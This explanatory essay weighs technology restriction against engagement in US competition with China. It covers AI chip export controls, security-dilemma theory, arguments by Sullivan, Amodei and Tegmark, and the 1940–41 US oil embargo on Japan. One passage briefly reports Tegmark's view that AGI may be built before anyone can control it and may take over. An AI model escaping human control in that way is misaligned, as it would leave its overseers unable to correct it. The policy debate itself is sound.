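# Restriction or engagement: how a democracy should compete with an autocratic rival

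## What restriction, engagement and openness mean

Governments and scholars disagree about how a democracy should compete with an autocratic rival. Some hold that the democracy stays ahead by denying the rival key technology, others that it does so by keeping open the exchange, talent and markets that made it strong, and by not threatening the rival. The United States and China are the main case today, and on 19 November 2026 Washington did some of each. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force new limits on AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same day, President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes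 linger* (2026).

Restriction is any policy that limits a rival's access to technology, knowledge, capital or people. For example, the first Trump administration cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from American semiconductors (*Hard Then, Harder Now*, Texas National Security Review, 2025). Containment is a broader strategy of limiting a rival's power as a whole, and restriction is one of its tools. The standard example is American policy toward the Soviet Union after 1947, which combined an embargo with alliances and overseas bases. Writers often blur the two terms. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, use "containment" for the chip controls alone, while the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Beijing's Power* rejects containment as impractical but then calls for a global effort to constrain China.

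Engagement is a policy of trade, exchange and negotiation with a rival, meant to influence the rival or benefit from it. One example is the Board of Trade that Washington and Beijing set up after their leaders' May 2026 summit. Openness is the free movement of ideas, people and goods into and out of a society, whatever its policy toward any one rival. A university practises openness when it hires the best physicist who applies, from any country, and it can do so without negotiations between governments.

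A country can have engagement or openness without much of the other. The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989, but over the same decades many Chinese scientists came to work in its laboratories. American law treats showing controlled know-how to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so some of those scientists' employers need a licence. In 2020 BIS refused three of 482 applications for such licences for Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. That count excludes refused visas and cases where no one applied. China, by contrast, trades with nearly everyone, yet its censors block Google, Facebook and the New York Times, as the trade scholar Joshua Meltzer points out in a written exchange among Brookings Institution scholars, Hass, Kim and colleagues (2021). In the same exchange the economist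 David Dollar advises the United States not to close itself off in response, because openness has served the American economy well. He would still restrict access to sensitive technologies, but admits that deciding what to restrict is very hard in practice.

### How an export control works

An export control forbids sending a listed item abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Weapons fall under a separate law.

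An exporter begins with the Commerce Control List, which describes items by technical thresholds. Its national security entries follow a list shared by the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the United States adds others on its own for purposes such as crime control or regional stability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Around 2020, before the chip controls, 97.9 percent of listed technology exports to China, worth $22.1 billion, went without a licence, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. When a sale does need a licence, officials may weigh the application on its merits or start from a presumption of denial.

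The buyer matters because BIS keeps an Entity List of named companies and institutions. Hull (2023), a former BIS official, told a congressional commission that the bureau can require a licence for exports to a listed party. An exporter may therefore need a US licence to sell a listed firm in Shanghai a component that any other firm there could order freely. Controls on end use depend on the purpose of a sale. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when the seller knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of compute (processing power) to companies headquartered in China.

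The United States also claims authority over goods outside its borders. Under BIS regulations, an American item remains subject to American export rules wherever it goes, so a chip sold to Malaysia may need a licence before it moves on to China. A foreign-made product is also covered if controlled American content makes up more than a certain share of its value. *Section 734.4* of the regulations sets that share at 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few under the strictest embargoes, and for some items any amount is enough.

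The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can reach a product with no American parts. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, it can cover an item that is the direct product of specified technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip to a Chinese customer's design, on a machine built with specified American technology, the chip can come under American jurisdiction because of the machine. Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on the item, destination, use and user. Foreign firms mostly comply because few advanced chipmakers can do without American tools and software.

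### "Small yard, high fence"

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, used the phrase "small yard, high fence" for the chip controls of October 2022 and for much that followed. Fortune's *China export controls on chip metals self-defeating, says Jake Sullivan* (2023) reported that in July 2023 he spoke of "a small yard of restrictions on technology with national security implications" with a high fence around it. He was promising few but strict controls, under which the government would firmly refuse sales of the restricted technology while ordinary trade with China continued. Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reported that Sullivan said the following year that it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War's near-absence of trade between rivals.

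A narrow list is easier to enforce, and allies are more willing to join it. But the metaphor gives no rule for choosing what to restrict. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told a conference of the Sydney-based United States Studies Centre that the idea originally meant staying one to two generations ahead of China. Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible". A fixed gap lets older technology come off the list as the frontier advances, but if the goal is the largest possible lead, it is hard to say when anything becomes safe to sell.

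Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that controls meant for a few technologies have spread to whole supply chains. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds the same drift in the Cold War and offers three causes: civilian industry feeds military power, so the line between them keeps moving; governments use controls to punish unrelated conduct; and politicians compete to look tough. Geoffrey Gertz, in The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), blames the policy's aim of transforming technology competition without upending the world economy. Advocates of tighter controls reply that advanced compute could shape future military balances, which makes limits prudent even at a high cost. If they are right about the technology, the spread of controls does not prove that the policy has failed, because there are also more things worth controlling.

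### The security dilemma, and threats that work

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a large navy of its own, Britain saw it as a threat.

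Jervis models the problem with a game called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each of two states chooses to restrain itself or to arm. Both like mutual restraint best, then arming alone, then arming together, and last of all restraining themselves while the other arms. If these outcomes are scored 4, 3, 2 and 1, purely for illustration, restraint is the better choice only if a state thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint too. If the worst outcome is scored −3 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 83 percent. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up in an arms race, and this becomes more likely the more each fears being the only one to hold back. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does before it arms.

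Two further conditions matter in Jervis's account. If defensive weapons are visibly different from offensive ones, as coastal forts are from an invasion fleet, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. If defence is easier than attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. Dual-use technology fits the first condition badly because the same chip can run a hospital's software or help to design a weapon. Washington can see a limit on the chip's sale as self-protection while Beijing sees it as an effort to hold China down.

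The dilemma assumes, perhaps wrongly, that both sides mainly want safety. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, accept that China and the United States may be caught in such a spiral but deny that China and Taiwan are. They argue that Beijing wants political control of the island and that concessions to a state with that aim invite more aggression. Much of the disagreement over restriction is about the rival's aims, which can't be determined from export statistics.

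Even so, Kuo and colleagues agree with their opponents that deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening to punish it, needs assurances as well as threats. The rival must believe that it will be punished if it acts and spared if it holds back, since otherwise it has no reason to hold back. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, the political scientist Reid Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, by different counts. Pauly blames an "assurance dilemma", in which whatever a state does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein concluded that sanctions on Iraq would stay whatever he did. He told his advisers that the choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he defied the inspectors.

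Pauly's evidence is mixed. Iran partly scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under the threat of force, even though the United States had not tried to reassure it. The cases also involve pressing governments to give up nuclear programmes, which differs from deterring an attack, so they support the point about deterrence only by analogy.

"Strength without threat", the phrase for the alternative to restriction, makes most sense as strong defences combined with a conditional assurance. Taken literally, it would rule out deterrence, since a deterrent is a threat. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes the conditional assurance, "if you comply, I will not harm you", from a general "I mean you no harm". Under the conditional version, the democracy becomes hard to attack or coerce, and the rival can keep what it has as long as it holds back. Export controls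 fit this approach only if they too are conditional. A government that wants to keep its lead as large as possible cannot offer to lift them in return for good behaviour, so its controls may slow the rival but give it little reason to behave better.

### What counts as a better position

Both sides say they want to improve the democracy's long-run strategic position, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Sullivan measured it by relative technology, meaning a lead of several generations, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). Tellis (2014), in *Balancing Without Containment*, worried about relative power more broadly. By that measure, trade that enriches both countries is a loss if China gains more. Judged by Americans' own living standards, the same trade is a gain, and Dollar warns that large-scale decoupling would slow their growth.

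Other sources emphasise different concerns. An essay in the journal Democracy lists alliances and openness to immigrants among America's greatest strengths, which a bad strategy could squander. The Quincy Institute's *A Restraint Approach to U.S.–China Relations* ranks strategies largely by how dangerous they are, so a policy that raised the risk of war would score badly even if it widened the technological lead. Chhabra (2019) puts the defence of democracy and liberal values at the centre, which draws attention to how a policy affects free institutions at home and abroad.

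These rankings change what we can conclude from the evidence. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom to coordinate an embargo on military technology for the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* observes that the embargo clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. But it may well have helped if the purpose was to keep a Western lead in advanced weapons. In 1978, the Pentagon official who had run the American controls estimated that the controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of about two to five years.

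## The arguments on each side

The case for restriction rests on four claims about what a rival gains from open ties and loses without them. The case against restriction rests on four other claims, but the people who make them do not all want the same policy. Some would sell China more chips, while others would prefer that no country build the most powerful AI for now.

### The case for restriction

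The transfer claim is that open ties give the rival the means to catch up. A rival that can buy the best machines and learn from the engineers who use them does not have to repeat the research behind them, so the democracy pays for part of the rival's progress. The claim is strongest where that progress has military uses. In *Back & Forth 5*, an exchange published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman point to Beijing's policy of civil-military fusion, which aims to turn commercial breakthroughs into military ones quickly. Sullivan made a similar argument about Trump's decision in December 2025 to license exports of the H200, a powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. He told The Wire China that China's biggest problem at the AI frontier was a shortage of compute, and that the United States was "solving China's problem for it".

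Critics answer that China no longer depends on borrowed ideas. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that about half the world's AI researchers are in China. Sullivan partly agrees, writing in *The Tech High Ground* (2026) that Washington was wrong to see China as a copycat that would keep needing Western technology. China now makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and Sullivan would let Chinese battery firms work with Ford, under safeguards, to give the United States access to their technology. In batteries, the United States may therefore gain more know-how from open ties than it gives away. The argument that open ties transfer technology to the rival is stronger for advanced chips, where the United States and its allies still lead.

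The argument for delay is that the rival depends on inputs the democracy controls, so denying them slows the rival more than it hurts the democracy. This is why Sullivan abandoned the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. In his September 2022 speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, he called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers", meaning that a lead in them speeds up work in many other fields. He also said that the controls imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, which he took to show that export controls could weaken an adversary as well as slow its progress.

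Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) how denying chips to an AI developer would slow it. Models improve as developers use more computing to train them. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods also cut the cost of reaching any given level, by his guess to about a quarter of the previous year's. Developers have spent the savings on larger models instead of buying fewer chips. A method that one company discovers soon spreads to the others, and if everyone has the same methods, the company with more chips can train the better model.

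Amodei wrote this after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at a lower cost, which led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Some were probably smuggled, and others had arrived before a ban or were still legal to sell. Amodei answered that the most powerful AI would soon require millions of chips. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred billion.

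Paul Triolo disputed the claim that chip controls are delaying China in Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?*, a 2025 debate. He said Chinese companies were only about three months behind and had enough stockpiled and home-made chips for two or three more generations of models. He also said supporters of the controls had first promised results within a few years and were now talking about a decade. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund replied that the three months referred to models, and that no expert thought China was three months from making the best chips. They could both be right. If Chinese models are close but Chinese chip factories are far behind, the delay may appear later, when developers need far more chips to train the next models and serve their users.

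The exposure claim is that open ties give the rival leverage over the democracy, through supplies it can cut off or through people and companies that censor themselves to keep its favour. Sullivan thinks Beijing wants to make the world dependent on China and China independent of everyone else. To do that, China needs to control only a few things that others cannot do without, rather than lead in every technology, and he thinks it already has such control in processed rare earths, batteries and ingredients for medicines. Software is another source of exposure. Sullivan opposes letting millions of Chinese cars onto American roads because they run on Chinese software, and he cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign that planted malware in American infrastructure for use in a crisis.

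All this is a good reason to find other suppliers and keep some Chinese products out, but a much weaker reason to refuse to sell chips to China, since relying on American chips exposes the buyer. Refusing can even make the democracy's own exposure worse in the short run, because it gives the rival a reason to use its leverage. Sullivan, who is judging his own policy, replies that restraint limits retaliation. He told The Wire China that a small yard showed Beijing that Washington could go further and had chosen not to. China responded to the chip controls with limits on germanium and gallium that he calls manageable, whereas Trump's 145 percent tariff in 2025 drew a much heavier response.

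The timing claim is that restriction is worthwhile even if it secures only a temporary lead, because that lead would come in a decisive period. Amodei made this claim in a 2024 essay that the physicist Max Tegmark quotes at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the technology's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same terms. Amodei thinks even a temporary lead could be enough because AI can help build better AI, which might let the leader pull further ahead.

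In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that denying chips to autocracies would also make AI safer. If autocracies fall a few years behind, democracies can use that time to build AI more carefully. He doubts the delay could last longer than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers whose supply of chips the controls restrict. According to The Decoder, critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition. Others point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

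### The case against restriction

The substitution claim is that the rival builds or buys replacements while the democracy's firms lose sales. Marco Macchiavelli, a finance professor who argues against Girishankar and Borman in the CSIS exchange, says that American suppliers cannot easily replace the Chinese customers they lose, so their revenue and profits fall and they have less to spend on research. Their Chinese competitors gain customers who would have preferred the American product, and those sales pay for Chinese research. The Internet Governance Project, an American research group, argued in 2026 that Congress had become so fixed on slowing China that it had forgotten what made the United States a leader. The group cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls have cost American suppliers $158 billion in market value.

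Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that export controls could give the Chinese company Huawei a protected market and that licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He does not oppose every safeguard. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its chips to check who was using them and where, as ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reported.

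Nvidia makes money from selling chips in China, and the Internet Governance Project acknowledges that Huang's views match his company's interest. But other companies gain from restriction. The group cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, has been a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill that would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Since companies on both sides have a financial interest, it makes more sense to judge the arguments on their merits.

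Sullivan replies that Beijing had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before Washington considered the controls. Girishankar and Borman agree, and say the question is whether China would have advanced faster without the controls. Macchiavelli admits that there is little or no evidence on how much they have sped up Chinese innovation. Amodei thinks China will build its own chips whatever Washington does, so American chip sales cannot make it dependent and only help it in the meantime.

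Beijing's conduct fits Amodei's view fairly well. When Washington offered the H200, China approved some imports but attached conditions to protect its drive for self-reliance, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen…* (2026). If Beijing limits purchases of American chips even when Washington allows them, Huawei's market is partly protected with or without the controls.

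The influence claim is that ties with a rival moderate its conduct or preserve leverage over it. Fewer people now hope for moderation. In a speech archived by The American Presidency Project, a Biden administration official said that economic integration had not stopped China from expanding its military ambitions in its region, or Russia from invading its neighbours. Trade was not enough to restrain either country, though they might have behaved differently without it.

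The argument that selling chips to a rival gives a country leverage is harder to dismiss. A country that relies on American chips has something to lose, and Macchiavelli calls export controls "a self-inflicted wound" because they push China to do without American technology. But leverage works only if the rival believes the seller might cut it off, and that belief gives it good reason to look for another supplier. So a government can lose its leverage by cutting off sales, and may lose some even without doing so.

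The provocation claim applies the security dilemma to technology: the rival sees restrictions as hostile, which makes conflict more likely. At the 2025 Open to Debate event, the former diplomat Susan Thornton warned that the export controls had put Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, at the center of the AI contest. Triolo said they had also prevented any real cooperation on AI safety between the two countries. Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, answered that taking control of Taiwan's chip production would be one of Beijing's aims in any invasion. If so, China had reason to want Taiwan's factories before the controls, though it might want them more once it could not buy their best chips.

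Sullivan can point out that the first big chip controls did not end talks on AI risk. In November 2024, two years after those controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the talks had not achieved much. Sullivan told The Wire China that it took a year to get Beijing to accept what he calls "a super obvious statement".

Tegmark expects that if democracies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, China will race too and both sides will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks developers will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and then everyone will lose, whoever finishes first. In Jervis's stag hunt, a state that expects its rival to arm does best to arm as well. If Tegmark is right, a state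 gains nothing by racing, even if it is sure that its rival will race, because the winner would end up no better off than the loser.

Tegmark says that supporters of the entente accept that AI could take over, and differ from him mainly in predicting that they will keep control of it. If they are right, one side can win the competition, and the loser may have to live under an autocracy that nobody can challenge. So the dispute depends on how likely each disaster is and which would be worse.

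Tegmark wants countries to replace the race with safety standards for AI like those for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any tool that met the standards, but they would have to hold back AGI until they could give numerical guarantees that it was safe. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and to coordinate their rules later. Amodei does not see how anyone could persuade autocracies to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any way to enforce a deal.

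Tegmark's objection applies only to the half of the entente that calls for building AI quickly. A government could refuse to sell chips to China while also slowing its own companies down. In his 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a mild form of this, in which democracies use some of their lead to work on safety but keep enough of it to win.

### Coming to resemble the rival

The values argument against restriction is that it erodes the free exchange and equal treatment that give the democracy its advantage. This is true only if free institutions make a country stronger and restriction damages those institutions.

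The best-known warning came from George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow. In a long telegram to Washington in February 1946, he wrote that the greatest danger in dealing with Soviet communism was that Americans would "become like those with whom we are coping". He thought much would depend on the health of American society. Kennan was also the main author of containment, and he wanted Americans to resist the Soviet Union without giving up their own way of doing things.

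In a 1941 article, the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that a democracy could become a "garrison state", in which the constant expectation of war makes "specialists on violence" the most powerful group in society. Leaders judge everything by its use in war and manage the economy and public opinion accordingly, while elections and legislatures stop mattering. The historian Aaron Friedberg later argued that the United States escaped this during the Cold War because Americans' distrust of state power limited taxes, conscription and industrial planning. He also thought those limits helped the country outlast the Soviet Union. His account suggests that a democracy can restrict a rival for decades without becoming a garrison state, but also that its free institutions were part of its strength.

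Other scholars explain where that strength might come from. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England could borrow far more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament could now stop the king from defaulting on his debts. Cheap credit helped Britain in its long wars with France. Charles Lipson argued that democracies make reliable allies because their open politics let other governments see whether they mean to keep a promise. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson add that autocrats tend to block inventions that threaten their hold on power, while more open societies let new firms replace old ones. Writers on "smart authoritarianism" reply that an autocracy can allow enough freedom for innovation without giving up political control.

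If these theories are right, the democracy should worry less about its rival and more about its own institutions. *Winning the great race on technology*, an opinion article in The Hill, compares the democracy to a runner who can either hobble the opponent or run faster. It recommends giving American researchers better incentives, because the attempt to slow China down is reaching its limits.

Defenders of export controls can reply that a narrow control on goods need not restrict anyone's liberty. A rule against Nvidia shipping a chip to Shanghai does not stop an American from publishing a paper or a Chinese student from enrolling at MIT, and it does not affect Parliament's or Congress's control of public debt. A government can consistently restrict a few machines and stay open to people. Sullivan's 2022 speech paired export controls with easier immigration for foreign scientists, and he called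 the country's ability to attract them its "superpower".

The values claim is stronger for restrictions on knowledge and people than for restrictions on goods. Requiring a licence to show a design to a Chinese colleague limits what scientists can say to each other, and refusing a visa because of nationality treats people unequally. Sullivan's position therefore depends on keeping restrictions narrow, which governments have found hard to do.

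Rivalry can also change a democracy even if export controls don't. Amodei worries that democratic governments could use powerful AI against their own citizens. He would allow every use of AI for national defence "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he rules out mass surveillance and propaganda at home. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a more ordinary problem, that governments drop safety rules for AI companies to keep ahead of China. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that so short a lead does not justify giving up permanent safeguards. A supporter of chip controls could agree with all of this, since denying China chips might make a democracy feel less pressure to relax its own safety rules.

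### When the decisive period falls

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman reduce the problem to three questions. Will AI advance to superintelligence, far surpassing people and able to improve itself, or will it level off for a long time? Are breakthroughs hard to copy? Is China racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate?

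The three questions have two possible answers each, which makes eight possible worlds. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". If AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, they think controls would help less and could even hinder the spread of American systems abroad. If China had good enough chips of its own, chip controls would be close to useless even with superintelligence within reach.

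Brookings used this framework in February 2026 to defend Trump's looser chip controls. It argued that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were a few years away and needed chips that only the United States could supply, because the first country to build it could gain a permanent advantage. But Brookings thought AI progress seemed to have stalled, so strict controls would shut American firms out of the biggest chip market for little gain. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the claim that it had stalled no longer holds, but the reasoning does. People who expect superintelligence within a few years have a much stronger case for chip controls than people who expect it in several decades.

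Some people doubt that there will be a decisive period. The Internet Governance Project denies that the AI race has a finish line and thinks wealth and power go to the countries that put new technology to use across their economies. Sullivan himself wrote in 2026 that the contest with China "has no end date" and will not end in a single moment of triumph. If so, supporters of controls cannot justify them by the prospect of a single decisive victory, and must show that they keep doing more good than harm year after year. Amodei says he would refuse to sell chips even if powerful AI were much further off, because he thinks the sales would never make China dependent.

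A hypothetical example shows how timing and substitution interact. Suppose that without controls a rival's yearly supply of chips starts at 100 and grows by 30 percent a year. With controls it starts at 40, but the rival invests heavily in its own factories and supply grows by 60 percent a year. After *t* years, yearly supply is 100 × 1.3^*t* without controls and 40 × 1.6^*t* with them. The two are equal when (1.6/1.3)^*t* = 2.5, or after about 4.4 years. Because chips last for several years, the total supplied since the controls began also matters, and with controls that total takes about 6.5 years to catch up.

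| Years | Yearly supply, no controls | Yearly supply, controls | Total so far, no controls | Total so far, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 169 | 102 | 263 | 133 |
| 4 | 286 | 262 | 707 | 473 |
| 6 | 483 | 671 | 1,459 | 1,343 |
| 8 | 816 | 1,718 | 2,728 | 3,570 |

The controls look very good if the decisive period is the first two years, because the rival gets about half as many chips as it would have without them. But if that period runs from year six to year eight, they look like a mistake, because the rival then gets 75 percent more chips than it would have without controls and makes more of them itself.

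The result also depends heavily on the growth rates. If controls do not speed up the rival's growth at all, its supply stays at 40 percent of what it would have been without them. If they raise its growth only from 30 to 40 percent a year, its yearly supply takes about 12 years, instead of 4.4, to reach the level it would have had without controls. If the rival had already decided to become self-reliant, and its supply would have grown by 50 percent a year anyway, then even 60 percent growth under controls would take about 14 years to close the gap. This is why Sullivan and Amodei insist that China's drive for its own chips came before the controls. If they are right, controls can be worth having even if the decisive period is a decade away. If Huang is right that controls greatly strengthen Chinese chipmakers, they are worth having only if that period comes soon.

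The example leaves out the democracy's own supply of chips and its use of the delay. Girishankar and Borman point out that a delay is worth little if Americans do not use it to invest and develop new technology.

### Which cases test which claims

The embargo on Japan in 1940–41 is the hardest test of the provocation claim, since it ended in war. Western controls on the Soviet bloc test the transfer and delay claims over four decades. American limits on satellite exports after 1999 test the substitution claim in an industry where foreign firms could offer replacements. China's entry into world trade is the main test of the influence claim. It also tests the transfer and exposure claims, because China gained know-how and control over supplies that other countries need. American science since 1982 tests the values claim, because restrictions there applied to people and ideas.

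The AI chip controls test the delay claim, and what China built in response tests the substitution claim. The AI controls that extended to allies in 2025–26 test whether a democracy that restricts its rival loses the partners that are supposed to be one of its strengths. China's retaliation, the trade truce and the AI safety talks of the same years are evidence about provocation, exposure and influence. None of the cases can settle the timing claim, because the decisive period for AI, if there is one, may still be under way or yet to come.

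## The American embargo on Japan, 1940–1941

Japan was already fighting a war of conquest in China when the United States began restricting exports to it in July 1940. The United States cut off more and more goods over the next year, ending with oil in August 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later.

### From export licences to an oil embargo

On 2 July 1940 Congress gave the president power to limit exports of goods the United States needed for its own defence. President Franklin Roosevelt first used it three days later, to stop sales of aircraft parts, chemicals and some minerals, according to *U.S. Moral Embargo on Exports to Japan*. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Jeffrey Record's 2009 study for the US Army War College, traces the steps that followed. On 25 July Roosevelt banned sales to Japan of aviation gasoline and some grades of scrap iron. In September, the month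 Japan allied itself with Germany and Italy, he banned all scrap iron, and Japanese steel mills had to run well below capacity. He added iron ore and steel to the ban in December and copper in January 1941.

Roosevelt let most oil exports to Japan continue because he thought stopping them was too dangerous. Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, which therefore supplied roughly 70 percent of Japan's oil. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. On 18 July 1941, when Japanese troops were about to enter the south of French Indochina, Roosevelt told his cabinet that stopping all oil would drive Japan to the Indies and "mean war in the Pacific". Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau recorded the remark in his diary, which is in the Federal Reserve's online archive, FRASER (1941). Six days later Roosevelt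 made the same argument in public, saying in his *Remarks to the Volunteer Participation Committee of the Office of Civilian Defense* (1941) that letting oil go to Japan had kept war out of the South Pacific for two years.

The cabinet therefore agreed to freeze Japan's money in the United States but release enough to buy a fixed quota of low-grade fuel. Roosevelt signed the freeze on 26 July, just after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. A further order on 1 August banned aviation fuel but allowed other oil products up to the usual or pre-war quantities, as the Nelson Evening Mail's *No Oil for Japan* (1941) reported.

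The rules still allowed Japan to buy oil if it obtained an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend its frozen dollars, but officials who wanted a harder line, led by Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every request. Roosevelt found out in August and let the refusals stand. Record suggests that he may have feared looking weak or decided that war was coming anyway. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was not an accident but a deliberate result of policies going back to the years after the First World War. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

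Japanese leaders disagreed about how long their oil would last. Jeffrey Record puts the stockpile at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that it would keep the fleet fighting for a year and a half, according to the US Army historian Louis Morton in *Japan's Decision for War*. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the economic planning board, gave a shorter estimate, telling a conference on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even under strict limits on civilian use.

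That conference decided to keep negotiating while getting ready for war by the end of October. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, a chronology from Japan's historical archives, gives the later dates. On 12 October Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and his foreign minister discussed ways to reach a settlement, including withdrawing troops from China. The army minister, Hideki Tojo, strongly opposed this, and within a week he replaced Konoe. On 5 November the leadership approved two last proposals to Washington, with a deadline at the end of the month. Secretary of State Cordell Hull rejected the second on 26 November. By then the fleet bound for Hawaii had sailed, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. The government formally chose war on 1 December and attacked on the 7th.

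### Why war now looked better than war later

Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals argue that it does, because both sides would lose their trade in a war. Realists argue that a state which depends on others for vital goods is vulnerable and may use force to escape that dependence. In *When Trade Leads to War* (2022), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that either side can be right, depending on what the dependent state expects. His trade expectations theory holds that leaders who expect trade to last will let their country grow more dependent, because trade makes it richer and eventually stronger. If they come to expect a cut-off, they foresee economic and then military decline, and force becomes more attractive, even if the amount of trade is the same.

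Copeland thinks Japan went through both stages. From 1880 to 1930 it relied on foreign markets and grew. In the 1930s Britain, France and the United States retreated into closed trading blocs, so Japan tried to control more of its neighbours' resources. This made Japan look more aggressive and gave the Western powers new grounds for restricting its imports, much as armies provoke each other in a security dilemma.

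A shrinking stock of oil also sets a deadline for going to war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Japan's leaders score victory at 100, defeat at 0, giving in to American demands at 20, and a return of trade on acceptable terms at 80. They think they have a 30 percent chance of winning a war now, so fighting now scores 30. If their chances would be just as good in a year, they would lose nothing by waiting, since trade might resume and they could still fight if it did not. But suppose a lack of oil will cut their chance of winning to 10 percent by then. Fighting next year would score only 10, so if trade had not resumed they would do better to give in and take 20. If *q* is the chance that trade resumes, waiting scores 80*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which is more than 30 only when *q* is above one in six.

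The more humiliating it is to give in, the higher the chance of renewed trade must be to make waiting worthwhile. Nagano said that surrender without a fight would mean Japan's spiritual as well as physical ruin. If giving in has a value of 0, the same as defeat, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of renewed trade is above 29 percent.

Japan was losing naval strength relative to the United States as well as running down its oil. Its navy had 70 percent of the tonnage of the American navy in late 1941, and Japanese planners correctly expected American shipbuilding to cut that to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Acheson, who was comparing war with peace, believed that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. Many of Japan's leaders also thought they would probably lose a long war, but they saw the alternatives as submission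 or war in 1943, when the naval balance would be worse.

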